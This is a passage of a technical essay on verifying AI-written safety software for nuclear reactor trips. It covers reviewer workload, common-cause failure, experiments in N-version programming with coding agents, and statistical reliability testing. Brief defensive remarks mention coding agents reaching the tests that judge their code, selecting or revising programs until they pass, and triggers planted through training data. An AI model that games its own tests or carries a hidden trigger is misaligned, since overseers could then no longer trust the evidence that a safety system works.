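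Ordinary engineering controls prevent much of this. The verifiers can keep the final tests on a computer that the agent cannot access, and build the program themselves from the agent's source code. They can draw fresh readings from each band for every run. They also need to test the values around each limit, as the task force requires for every input variable. Even then, the tests only sample the program's behaviour, so somebody still has to read the code.

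### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 150 lines an hour. A model can produce 5,000 lines in well under an hour, but reading them would take 33 hours, most of a working week. If the schedule allows two days, the reviewer has to read twice as fast or skip half the code.

Software projects faced pressure to cut independent verification long before AI. In a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies argued that independent verification should cover more when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, especially if changes are large and deadlines critical. They also observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it instead. Language models make large changes easy to produce, so a project that uses them may have to choose between expanding and cutting verification every few weeks.

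Rare faults also make it hard for a reviewer to stay alert. If the 5,000 lines contain two faults, the reviewer reads for about 16 hours per fault.

IEEE points out that a low number of anomalies for the size of the program may mean good software, poor verification or some of both. Engineers can learn more by planting known faults in a copy of the code before it is reviewed. If the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults and seven real ones, they seem to find about 70% of faults, which suggests that there were ten real faults and three remain. That estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones. For example, a wrong constant is usually easier to see than a missing case, such as the missing vote for R4b.

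It is also better for the reviewer to work from R1 to R6 before reading the code, and write down what should happen in awkward cases, such as all four channels crossing the limit at once. The reviewer can then compare the code with those expected results. A reviewer who reads the code first tends to ask whether it looks reasonable, and a program that trips on exactly two signals can look reasonable even though it would not trip on four. Writing down the expected results first takes more time, but it is what IEEE's demand for an independent understanding means in practice.

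The project can also limit how fast code reaches the verifiers. The task force recommends that coding start only after the verification team has approved the design, and requires developers to justify any module that exceeds a set size. A developer could add a rule that the model delivers no new function until the verifiers have finished checking the previous one. Conventional tools can remove coding-rule violations beforehand, so that the verifiers can spend their time on the logic.

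Corrections need the same care. The NRC describes cases in which a correction was wrong and the analysis was too limited to reveal the new error. A model's correction can be harder to analyse than a programmer's because the model may rewrite the whole voting function to repair R4b.

### An AI reviewer with no claim to independence

There is still a good case for AI review. A model can read every version of every function within minutes, at little cost, and without the fatigue a human reviewer would feel after six hours. Its review can be useful even if it is not independent. If the model reports that four simultaneous signals fail to trip the reactor, an engineer can run that case to check, even if the same model wrote the code. IEEE accepts a similar tradeoff in embedded verification, which compromises all three kinds of independence but gives developers rapid feedback. The task force wants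 developers to combine different verification methods, and AI review could be one of them.

An AI review that finds no faults is worth much less than one that reports a fault, because the remaining faults may be the ones that the model always misses. If a developer dropped a human check because the AI review found nothing, the review would become part of the safety demonstration, and the developer would have to justify relying on a tool that can miss faults.

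False alarms take time too. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 50 possible problems in the 5,000 lines, and four in five are wrong, roughly the share of false links in the traceability tests. Checking the 40 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, almost a third of the time needed to read the code.

Human verifiers may also become less careful once an AI model has reviewed the code. Suppose a program has ten faults, and human verifiers working alone would find 80% of them, leaving two. If an AI reviewer first removes five and the verifiers stay as careful as before, one fault remains. If they become less careful and find only 60% of the remaining five, two faults remain, the same number as without the AI review. The verifiers might find a smaller share even if they stay as careful, because the faults that survive the first review are likely to be harder to find.

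The developer can limit this effect by having its programmers use the model before they hand over the code, and by withholding the results from the independent verifiers until they have finished their own work. The verifiers can then run a different model on the final version. If it finds a real fault that they missed, they should correct it and find out why their own review did not catch it.

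## Common-cause failure and diversity between AI-written versions

Independent verifiers miss some faults, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Any fault they miss in the flux trip software is in all four channels, so voting between the channels does not protect against it.

The usual remedy for common-cause failure is diversity, which can mean differently written programs, different measurements or different technology. A second program used to be expensive because it took a second team. A language model can write ten versions of the flux trip in an hour, so a developer might run a different one in each channel. The benefit depends on how often the versions fail on the same demand, which is an occasion when the system must act.

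### How regulators analyse a shared fault

American regulators were concerned about common-cause failure before protection systems used software. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for it. The NRC's current guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), treats redundant digital systems as potentially vulnerable if they have identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, or unidentified dependencies. Four channels that run the same trip program meet at least two of these conditions.

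The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is. The applicant therefore assumes that it happens and works out the consequences. The policy that the agency's commissioners approved in May 2023 has four points:

1. The applicant assesses the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and its diversity, in as much detail as the system's risk significance calls for.
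2. The applicant analyses each postulated common-cause failure with realistic assumptions about the plant, with a risk-informed approach, or with both.
3. The applicant shows that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable.
4. The control room has displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, independent of the digital system and diverse from it. An applicant may propose something else that is equally safe.

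The basic method of analysis comes from NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 NRC report. The analyst assumes failures inside the digital protection system and determines which parts of the design need more protection. In the flux trip example, for each accident in the plant's safety report, the analyst would assume that all four channels fail to respond and check whether something else acts in time. Many plants have a separate system for transients in which the automatic shutdown fails, and the NRC accepts it as a diverse means if the same fault cannot disable it.

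That calculation does not depend on who wrote the program. If the plant stays within its limits even when the flux trip does not work at all, the applicant does not need to estimate how often a language model makes mistakes. The rules on code quality still apply.

A shared fault can also start equipment when it isn't needed. The NRC's reviewers consider this separately, because an unwanted action may be worse than no action. For example, one division of emergency cooling might start by mistake while the displays show that every division has started. Operators could take longer to resolve this than a total failure.

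An applicant can also try to remove a common-cause failure from further analysis. For a reactor trip system, the NRC accepts testing, diversity inside the digital system, or another approach with a sound technical basis. Testing has to cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. The whole flux trip program has 2⁵⁸ cases, which is too many to test, but testing a part of it this way might be possible. A voting block with four trip signals, four fault flags and no memory has only 256 input combinations. A developer could test them all, but someone would still have to read the code to confirm that the block stores nothing.

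The NRC's example of another approach is a watchdog timer that is independent of the software and puts the plant's equipment into its safe state. A watchdog catches a program that stops, but not one that keeps running and votes wrongly. A mathematical proof of the code would probably also need its own justification as another approach.

To count as diverse, two parts of the system must each be able to perform the safety function alone. They may not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. A language model that writes both parts and misreads R3 the same way each time is such a shared tool. Calling the model an author instead of a tool does not help much, because regulators then look for separate development teams, and one model could hardly count as two.

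For less important systems, the NRC accepts a lighter qualitative assessment, based on design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the agency wants to revise the guidance for this assessment by removing wording that appeared to stop plant owners from replacing a reactor protection system under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes that need no prior NRC approval. The comment period runs until 20 December 2026. If the NRC adopts the draft, an owner whose project qualifies under that rule could install a new protection program based on its own assessment, and the NRC might not know beforehand that a model had written it.

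The IEC has a standard on coping with common-cause failure, IEC 62340. When asked to take more account of foreign experience, NRC staff replied that they already cite NUREG/CR-7007, a report on diversity strategies that refers to the IEC standard. That report also contains a method for scoring how diverse a system is, but the NRC does not accept the score as the only justification because nobody has benchmarked it. A developer who used a second AI model for diversity would therefore need other justification besides the score.

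In the software diversity chapter (1.12) of its 2022 common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software acknowledges that total independence between systems seldom exists and is usually impossible to demonstrate, so regulators should not require it. Instead, the licensee must analyse what the diverse systems have in common, including compilers and verification methods, and justify each shared element.

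### What a shared model adds to the list

| Shared cause | How it could put one fault into two systems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Two models learned from the same public code, in which a popular timer routine overflows |
| Model weights | Two runs of one model both read R3 as "exactly two" |
| Prompt | An engineer gives both runs the wrong scale for the flux sensors |
| AI supplier | The makers of the main system and of its backup both use the same company's model |
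| Ambiguous requirement | Different models, and perhaps people too, fill the same gap in the same way |

Using separate prompts and models from different companies addresses some of these causes, but not the overlap in training data, since AI companies draw on much of the same public code. A weakness that an attacker planted in that code could reach both models. Rewriting R3 as "at least two" removes that ambiguity for every author, so it is the easiest and most effective repair in the table.

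A shared AI supplier is probably the easiest common factor to overlook. Suppose a plant buys its protection system from one manufacturer and the backup from another, in a different country and with different processors. The two systems appear very diverse, but programmers at both firms might use the same language model. The plant may never find out, because neither firm knows what the other uses. The licensee would have to ask both manufacturers and their subcontractors which models they use, and ask again before each software update.

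Using two models with different names may not provide enough diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same errors more often when they share a developer or a base architecture. A programming assistant sold under one brand may be another company's model with some extra training, so the licensee needs to know which model underlies each product.

Smart sensors can also link the main and backup systems. The task force warns that if both systems use the same type of sensor, they share its built-in software. If an AI model wrote some of that software, an error in its code could affect both systems even if the model wrote no part of either trip program.

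### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a majority vote determines the output. If the programs fail independently, each extra version greatly reduces the chance that a majority is wrong.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the Launch Interceptor Program in Pascal, without communicating. The program decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 mostly geometric conditions. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. A version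 failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

The programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. The team later traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in certain geometric calculations.

Avižienis and other supporters of the method objected that an experiment using students without a disciplined industrial process did not test it fairly. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption, independence, and had not tried to show that multiple versions are useless. They were right about independence, because even a small experiment can refute a general assumption. The objection still matters for the size of the effect, which could be smaller with professional teams and a better specification.

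Les Hatton later repeated part of the experiment with a different benchmark. He did not find that the versions failed independently either, but argued that using several can still give a worthwhile gain in reliability. The regulators' task force likewise accepts software diversity as a defence, but does not let a licensee simply multiply the failure probabilities of two programs.

### Why separate teams fail together

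Software versions written by two isolated teams can still fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder to handle correctly than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee expressed this as a formula in 1985.

Let q be the chance that a randomly produced version fails on a given demand. q is near zero for easy demands and higher for difficult ones. The chance that one version fails on a random demand is E[q], the average of q over all demands.

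Now take two versions produced separately. On one particular demand, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability q × q, or q². Over all demands, the chance that both fail is the average of q². By the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]², which gives:

P(both fail) = E[q]² + Var(q)

The first term is how often both programs would fail if they failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between demands, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. So in any realistic case, two separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

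Suppose q, the chance that a version fails on a given demand, is 0.01 for 1% of demands and 0 for the rest. One version then fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 10,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 100 million. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.01², or one in a million, which is 100 times as often. If the first version has failed, the demand must be one of the hard ones, so the second version has a 1% chance of failing too, rather than 0.01%.

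The same average failure rate can give very different results:

| Spread of difficulty | One version fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every demand has q = 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% of demands have q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% of demands have q = 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, a second version provides no benefit. This happens if a language model always misinterprets R3 as "exactly two", because every program it writes then fails when four channels cross the limit together. For repeated runs of one model, q is likely to be close to 1 on the demands that expose such a consistent error. Human programmers also make consistent errors, but a second programmer has at least a chance of making different ones.

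A developer can measure this better for a model than for people. A model can write a thousand versions of the same trip function, whereas no developer could hire a thousand teams to do so. The share of versions that fail on a demand estimates q for that demand. The estimate holds only for that model and prompt, and it needs a reliable test oracle because a thousand programs that give the same output may all be wrong.

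The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of versions. A particular pair may share no faults and never fail together, or it may share its worst fault. The regulator has to assess the pair that the plant will run.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods. Each method then has its own chance of failure on each demand, q₁ and q₂, and the result becomes:

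P(both fail) = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

The covariance is positive if the same demands are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and two versions can then fail together less often than independent ones. If each method has trouble with 1% of demands, as in the example, and the two methods share no hard demands, the versions never fail together. But if the methods share only a tenth of their hard demands, the versions fail together once in ten million demands, ten times as often as independent versions.

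A developer who wants to use AI-written versions therefore needs a second method that works well in the cases where the first works poorly. Changing the programming language, prompt or model might provide one, and researchers have tested all three.

### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) into 69 configurations, each producing one program. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

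Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every one from OpenAI's Codex. The worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio understates the problem, because an input counts only once even if many programs fail on it.

The other published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, about 14% of all pairs contain two programs from that group, and an average pair would fail together on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.15 in a million if programs with the same average failure rate failed independently.

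The shared fault is a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points lie almost in a line, even though a small circle would contain them. The specification was clear enough about this, but the agents used a familiar formula that does not always apply, in all three languages and with several different models.

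A rarer fault came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two conditions involve an angle, but it is unclear whether a program should compare the angle itself or 360 degrees minus the angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the prescribed rounding tolerance it changes the result in borderline cases. Programs from one Gemini model failed in those cases.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

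Voting does reduce failures, mostly by suppressing those that occur in only one program, which removes about 10,000 failures of the worst program. It does not correct the shared fault. A random group contains at least two of the 18 programs with that fault 31% of the time and then fails 419 times. 31% of 419 is about 130, close to the average of 131 failures. The worst groups also failed exactly 419 times.

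A protection system might instead let either of two programs trip the reactor alone, so that protection is lost only if both miss the same demand. On the same figures, about 86% of pairs would have almost no failures in common. But the developer could not know in advance which pairs those were, and every needless trip by either program would shut down the plant.

The experiment used one specification and one program per configuration, so the exact numbers would change in a repeat. The specification is four decades old and much discussed, so it may have been in the models' training data. Its geometry is harder than anything in R1 to R6. A trip function probably has fewer places where different versions could share a mistake of this kind, and more where they could misread the English in the same way.

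### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A broader experiment compared the three ways of varying the versions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and combined the outputs of groups of the remaining programs by voting.

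The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that voting achieved. A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would if the versions failed independently, and 0 means that it did not help.

| Versions in the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
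| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model does the most to make AI-written versions diverse, changing the language helps a little, and changing the prompt hardly matters. Even asking for an unconventional solution usually made no important difference. Groups of versions from different models still achieved less than half the benefit that full independence would allow, and groups of five achieved no larger a share of it than groups of three.

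The choice of models matters more than the number of versions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash complemented each other best, with a value of 0.59 for groups of three and 0.69 for groups of five. Some pairs of weak models became less reliable as the groups grew. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. A developer with one very good model may therefore lose reliability by adding a weaker one to the vote. The flawless Codex programs in the launch-interceptor experiment suggest the same.

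Failures matched across versions even more on edge cases, like the largest permitted input. This is a problem for a trip function because nearly all its difficult demands are edge cases, such as a reading of exactly 110%, four channels crossing the limit in one cycle, or a channel recovering from a fault during a transient.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. With different tests, these programs might have failed together, so a developer who measures diversity by comparing failures can easily overestimate it.

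Nogueira and colleagues argue that shared faults should be rarer in contest problems, which are small and precisely specified, than in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer. But their study left out the largest models of its time, and newer models make fewer mistakes, though it is unclear whether those mistakes are more similar. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with the others, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. The second result comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model has only a few wrong answers to choose from, so the code experiment is closer to the task of writing a trip function. Neither result can replace a test of the particular models on the particular function.

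Outside programming, the errors of models from different companies can be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is weak evidence about code, because forecasting errors arise differently from programming errors and GPT-4o is an old model, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different companies err independently.

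A developer who wants AI-written versions should choose models from different companies, check that they have different base models, and write the prompts separately. This would remove some shared faults, but none of the experiments supports a claim that the versions would fail independently.

### Different measurements and simpler technology

Software diversity means two programs perform the same function in different ways. With functional diversity, the systems work from different measurements. For example, if the reactor loses cooling, one system might trip on high temperature and the other on high pressure. The task force requires functional diversity wherever possible, and suggests giving at least one system a simple function, such as a fixed temperature limit, if the other needs complicated calculations.

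Suppose the plant has a second system that trips on high coolant pressure, and the same model writes both programs. Some of the model's mistakes would affect only one system. A wrong scale for the flux sensors would not affect the pressure sensors, and a filter that rejects flux readings above 120% has no direct counterpart in the other program. But both programs need voting logic, fault handling and a latch, and the model may make the same mistake in both versions of any of these.

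The same mistake in both programs need not defeat both systems. For example, each program might trip only if exactly two of its four signals are on, when it should trip on two or more. In a very fast transient, all four flux channels cross the limit in one cycle, so the first system does not trip. Pressure usually rises more slowly, and its four sensors differ slightly, so their signals are likely to come on one after another. The second system then trips when the count reaches two. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two systems have different hard demands, although one model wrote both.

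This protection does not cover the overflowing millisecond counter, because the overflow depends on the time since start-up, not on anything in the reactor. If both systems started together, both counters return to zero together, whatever the sensors measure. Starting the systems on different days would make them fail at different times, and the task force includes different timing among the practices that a licensee should consider. A shared operating system would also expose both functions to the same faults if they ran on one type of computer.

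The task force also lets redundant channels run the same function with different variable names, memory locations or execution order. A model could produce such variants in minutes. They help against faults that depend on where the computer stores a value, but each variant would still contain the same misreading of R3.

A simple backup without a computer protects best against errors shared by versions that the same AI model wrote. Relays and analogue comparators have no code, so they cannot contain the model's coding errors. If diverse systems perform category A functions and one of them is computer-based, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expects another to use no computer. The task force recommends considering such a backup.

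American policy is more flexible. The NRC accepts a backup that is not safety-grade if its quality is adequate for the job. It also accepts manual action if the operators have enough time. They often would not have enough time for the flux trip, since the reactor may need to shut down within seconds.

The backup must be free of software. Engineers can also build trip logic into a programmable chip, which they configure in a hardware description language. The chip runs no program in the ordinary sense, but both the NRC and ONR treat such logic like software. If a language model wrote both the chip's description and the main program, the two systems would come from the same model despite using different technologies.

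No form of diversity protects against an error in the safety analysis itself. If the analysts misjudge an accident and set all the limits too high, the computer and the relays will both respond too late. An AI model that helped with the safety analysis could cause such an error without writing any code, so the common-cause analysis has to cover that use too.

### Two weak versions

Regulators do not let a licensee use diversity to replace missing evidence that each version meets its own specification. Every version has to satisfy the full requirements for safety software. According to the task force, "Diverse unacceptable channels or components never make an acceptable system." A developer that cannot fully justify any one AI-written program therefore cannot make up for it by offering three from different companies, however cheap they are to produce.

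ONR similarly warns its inspectors about cases that combine several modest claims for computer-based systems into one large claim, because it is hard to determine how many faults those systems share.

This rule removes most of the saving. A careful reviewer would need about 100 hours to read three 5,000-line versions, compared with 33 for one, and each version also needs its own traceability links, tests and analysis. The same people should not review every version, since the task force lists independent verification teams as a good practice for diverse systems. A developer that claims very high reliability from software diversity has to use dissimilar means in every part of development. Any exception, such as using one model to write both test suites, should reduce the reliability claimed.

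The extra versions may be more useful as throwaway programs, like those that can expose gaps in R1 to R6. If they come from several companies' models, comparing their outputs can also reveal coding mistakes. In the launch-interceptor experiment, such a comparison would have exposed the circle mistake, because 30 programs produced one answer and 18 produced another. The developer can then correct the specification or the chosen program and discard the other versions, which need no qualification because the safety demonstration does not rely on them. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that every model makes, so the plant would still need a different measurement or a relay to guard against it.

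## Failure-probability claims from testing and operating history

Regulators do not let a licensee simply multiply the failure probabilities of two diverse programs, so each program needs its own justified figure. Engineers can estimate this figure by statistical testing, which runs the program on randomly drawn simulated emergencies. The method depends only on what the finished program does, so it works the same way for AI-generated and human-written code.

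### Where the targets come from

Some safety demonstrations contain no failure probability for the software because they rely on design rules and the strictest standards. Numerical targets usually come from a probabilistic safety assessment, in which analysts combine how often accidents start with the chance that each protective system fails. If the plant needs the flux trip once in ten years and the trip fails on one demand in 10,000, the plant goes unprotected once in 100,000 years on average.

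Where a reliability target exists, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires a plan for demonstrating that the target is met and an assessment of how much the plant's risk would change if the figure were different. It treats with "extreme caution" any claim that a single software-based system has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. The reliability of such a system cannot be measured precisely, and most estimates rest on expert judgement. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by a British study group, takes a similar view. It says that the reliability that can be demonstrated for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not require more.

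Plant designers have sometimes asked for much higher reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report targets of one failure in ten million demands for the protection system of the British plant Sizewell B, and one in a billion for the EPR, a later reactor design proposed for the UK.

### How many tests a claim needs

Each test is one demand: a simulated transient that should end in a reactor trip. If the program fails on a random demand with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, the developer needs enough tests that a program this bad would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

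(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 and C = 99%, n is about 46,050. The task force rounds this to about 50,000. The last column below assumes that each transient takes one minute on one protection computer.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
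| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | about 460,500 | 320 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 88 years |

These totals assume the program passes every test. If it fails one, the number of tests needed to support a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence rises to about 66,400. The 16,384 partition cases for the flux trip do not count towards any of these totals, because testers chose them to cover the specification rather than drawing them at random from the emergencies the plant might face.

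A confidence of 99% means that a program with a failure probability of one in 10,000 or worse would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. It does not mean that the program has a 99% probability of being good.

### What the tests take for granted

The formula holds only if the simulated demands are realistic, the tests are independent and the test oracle notices every failure.

Whoever wrote the code, test demands have to be realistic for the plant, with pressure, temperature and flux changing together as they would in a real transient. The program's state when the demand arrives also has to be realistic, and this does depend on who wrote the code. If an AI model adds a millisecond counter that overflows after 49.7 days, tests that each restart the program and run it for a minute will never reach the overflow. Testers can start the program from many different stored states, but they first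 have to read the code to find out what it stores.

Hidden memory in a program can also make test results dependent on each other. For example, an old fault flag that the program keeps after a reset can affect the next test. Restarting the program before each test removes this dependence, but the tests then can't reveal the fault.

Nobody can judge 46,050 results by hand, so the oracle has to be a program. An oracle derived from a model's reading of R3 would have the weakness of all AI-written oracles. In statistical testing, the oracle can instead check whether the simulated reactor stayed within its safe limits, which is better because the result does not depend on how anyone reads R3. If one demand in 1,000 is so fast that all four channels cross the limit in the same cycle, about 46 of the 46,050 tests would be of this kind, and a program that trips on exactly two signals would fail all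 of them.

A low failure rate on random demands is almost no evidence against a planted trigger, because an attacker who can influence the inputs could choose when to set it off.

### Choosing and repairing programs with the same tests

An AI model can write many versions of a program with little effort, so a developer could test them all and keep one that passes by chance. Human programmers rarely cause this problem. Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the flux trip, each of which fails on one demand in 10,000. Each version has a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests, so if the developer tests every version, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer could then present a perfect test record for a program that is no more reliable than the other 99.

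To keep the risk of accepting such a program at 1%, the developer would have to give each of the 100 versions about 92,100 tests. It is simpler to choose a version by other means and then test only that one, with newly drawn demands. If an agent revises its code after each failed test, the revised program also needs newly drawn demands, because those the agent has already seen are no longer a random sample for that program.

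After a program fails and the fault is corrected, keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the correction changed nothing can be more cautious than restarting the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) credits this result to Littlewood and Wright in 1997. If the program fails on test 5,000, starting again would take 46,050 more tests. Keeping the failure in the record would raise the required total to 66,400, leaving about 61,400 to run. After a late failure, starting again takes longer, so a careful assessor could require whichever number of further tests is larger.

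Even that may be too optimistic if the correction has made the program worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do. If a model rewrites the whole voting function to correct one line, the assessor has little reason to assume the rest of the program is as reliable as before.

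### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, is about software that controls aircraft and similar systems. Butler and Finelli, both NASA researchers, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

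They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found during debugging. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why such progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing each one improves reliability less. In tests of a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. A coding agent that tests and repairs its own work faces the same problem, even if it repairs each fault quickly.

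Part of this argument does not apply to a reactor trip. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly, but they set this case aside because real-time systems seldom fit it. Suppose a plant needs its flux trip once a year and the trip fails on one demand in 10,000. That is about one failure in 100 million hours, well within the range Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", but 32 days of tests can support it. The tests save time by skipping the long waits between demands, so the testers have to show that nothing builds up in the program during those waits the way the millisecond counter does.

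Littlewood and Strigini make a more general argument. An observer who starts with no particular belief about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failure can give it only an even chance of running as long again without failure. To give a program an even chance of running a million hours without failure after testing it for only a thousand, the observer must already have been almost that confident before the test.

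Other writers have often credited the pair with setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 article, they deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They note that some nuclear protection systems could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. The flux trip is nearly that small, which makes it easier to test.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

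The Bayesian method starts with the assessor's beliefs before testing and updates them with the results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a cautious form of it. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the flux trip program contains no faults. In the least favourable case, the program otherwise fails on slightly more than one demand in 10,000, because a worse program would be easier to catch. After n independent tests without failure, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the target is

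θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Solving this for a confidence of 99% gives:

| Belief before testing that the program has no faults | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 91,900 |
| 10% | about 67,900 |
| 50% | about 45,900 |
| 70% | about 37,500 |
| 90% | about 24,000 |

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent, using a reactor protection system with a 70% starting belief as an example. A long run of successes could then mean either that the program is good or that the tests keep repeating each other. Further successes can therefore eventually reduce confidence that the program meets its reliability target, unless the assessor thinks the program might have no faults.

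Confidence that a program has no faults also supports reliability claims over the life of the plant. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the probability of surviving n future demands without failure as θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ, where θ is the probability that the program has no faults and q is the probability that a faulty program fails on a given demand. This probability never falls below θ, however large n is.

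Much of the evidence in a safety demonstration supports this kind of belief. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that developers use good practice to avoid, find and rule out faults, so its use is evidence that a program may be perfect, but little evidence of whether it fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. Complete trace links and a clean code analysis can therefore raise θ for the flux trip, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

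The assessor should not overstate that belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety cases should treat an expert's doubt about a claim formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, but cannot say how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail on every demand. The 1% doubt therefore raises the worst-case chance of failure on a demand to about one in 100, roughly 100 times the claimed limit.

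### What a model's record is worth

A developer might try to base θ on the model's past performance. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule that if an observer starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed in all n projects, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten projects this is 92%. A firm might need decades to complete ten projects, but a model could write 1,000 trip functions in days, and if all of them were good, the rule would give 99.9%.

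The developer would have to establish that each of the 1,000 functions was good, which might take 46 million simulated demands, a feasible number on fast computers. The new function would also have to resemble the old ones. This condition is harder to meet, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two software products are.

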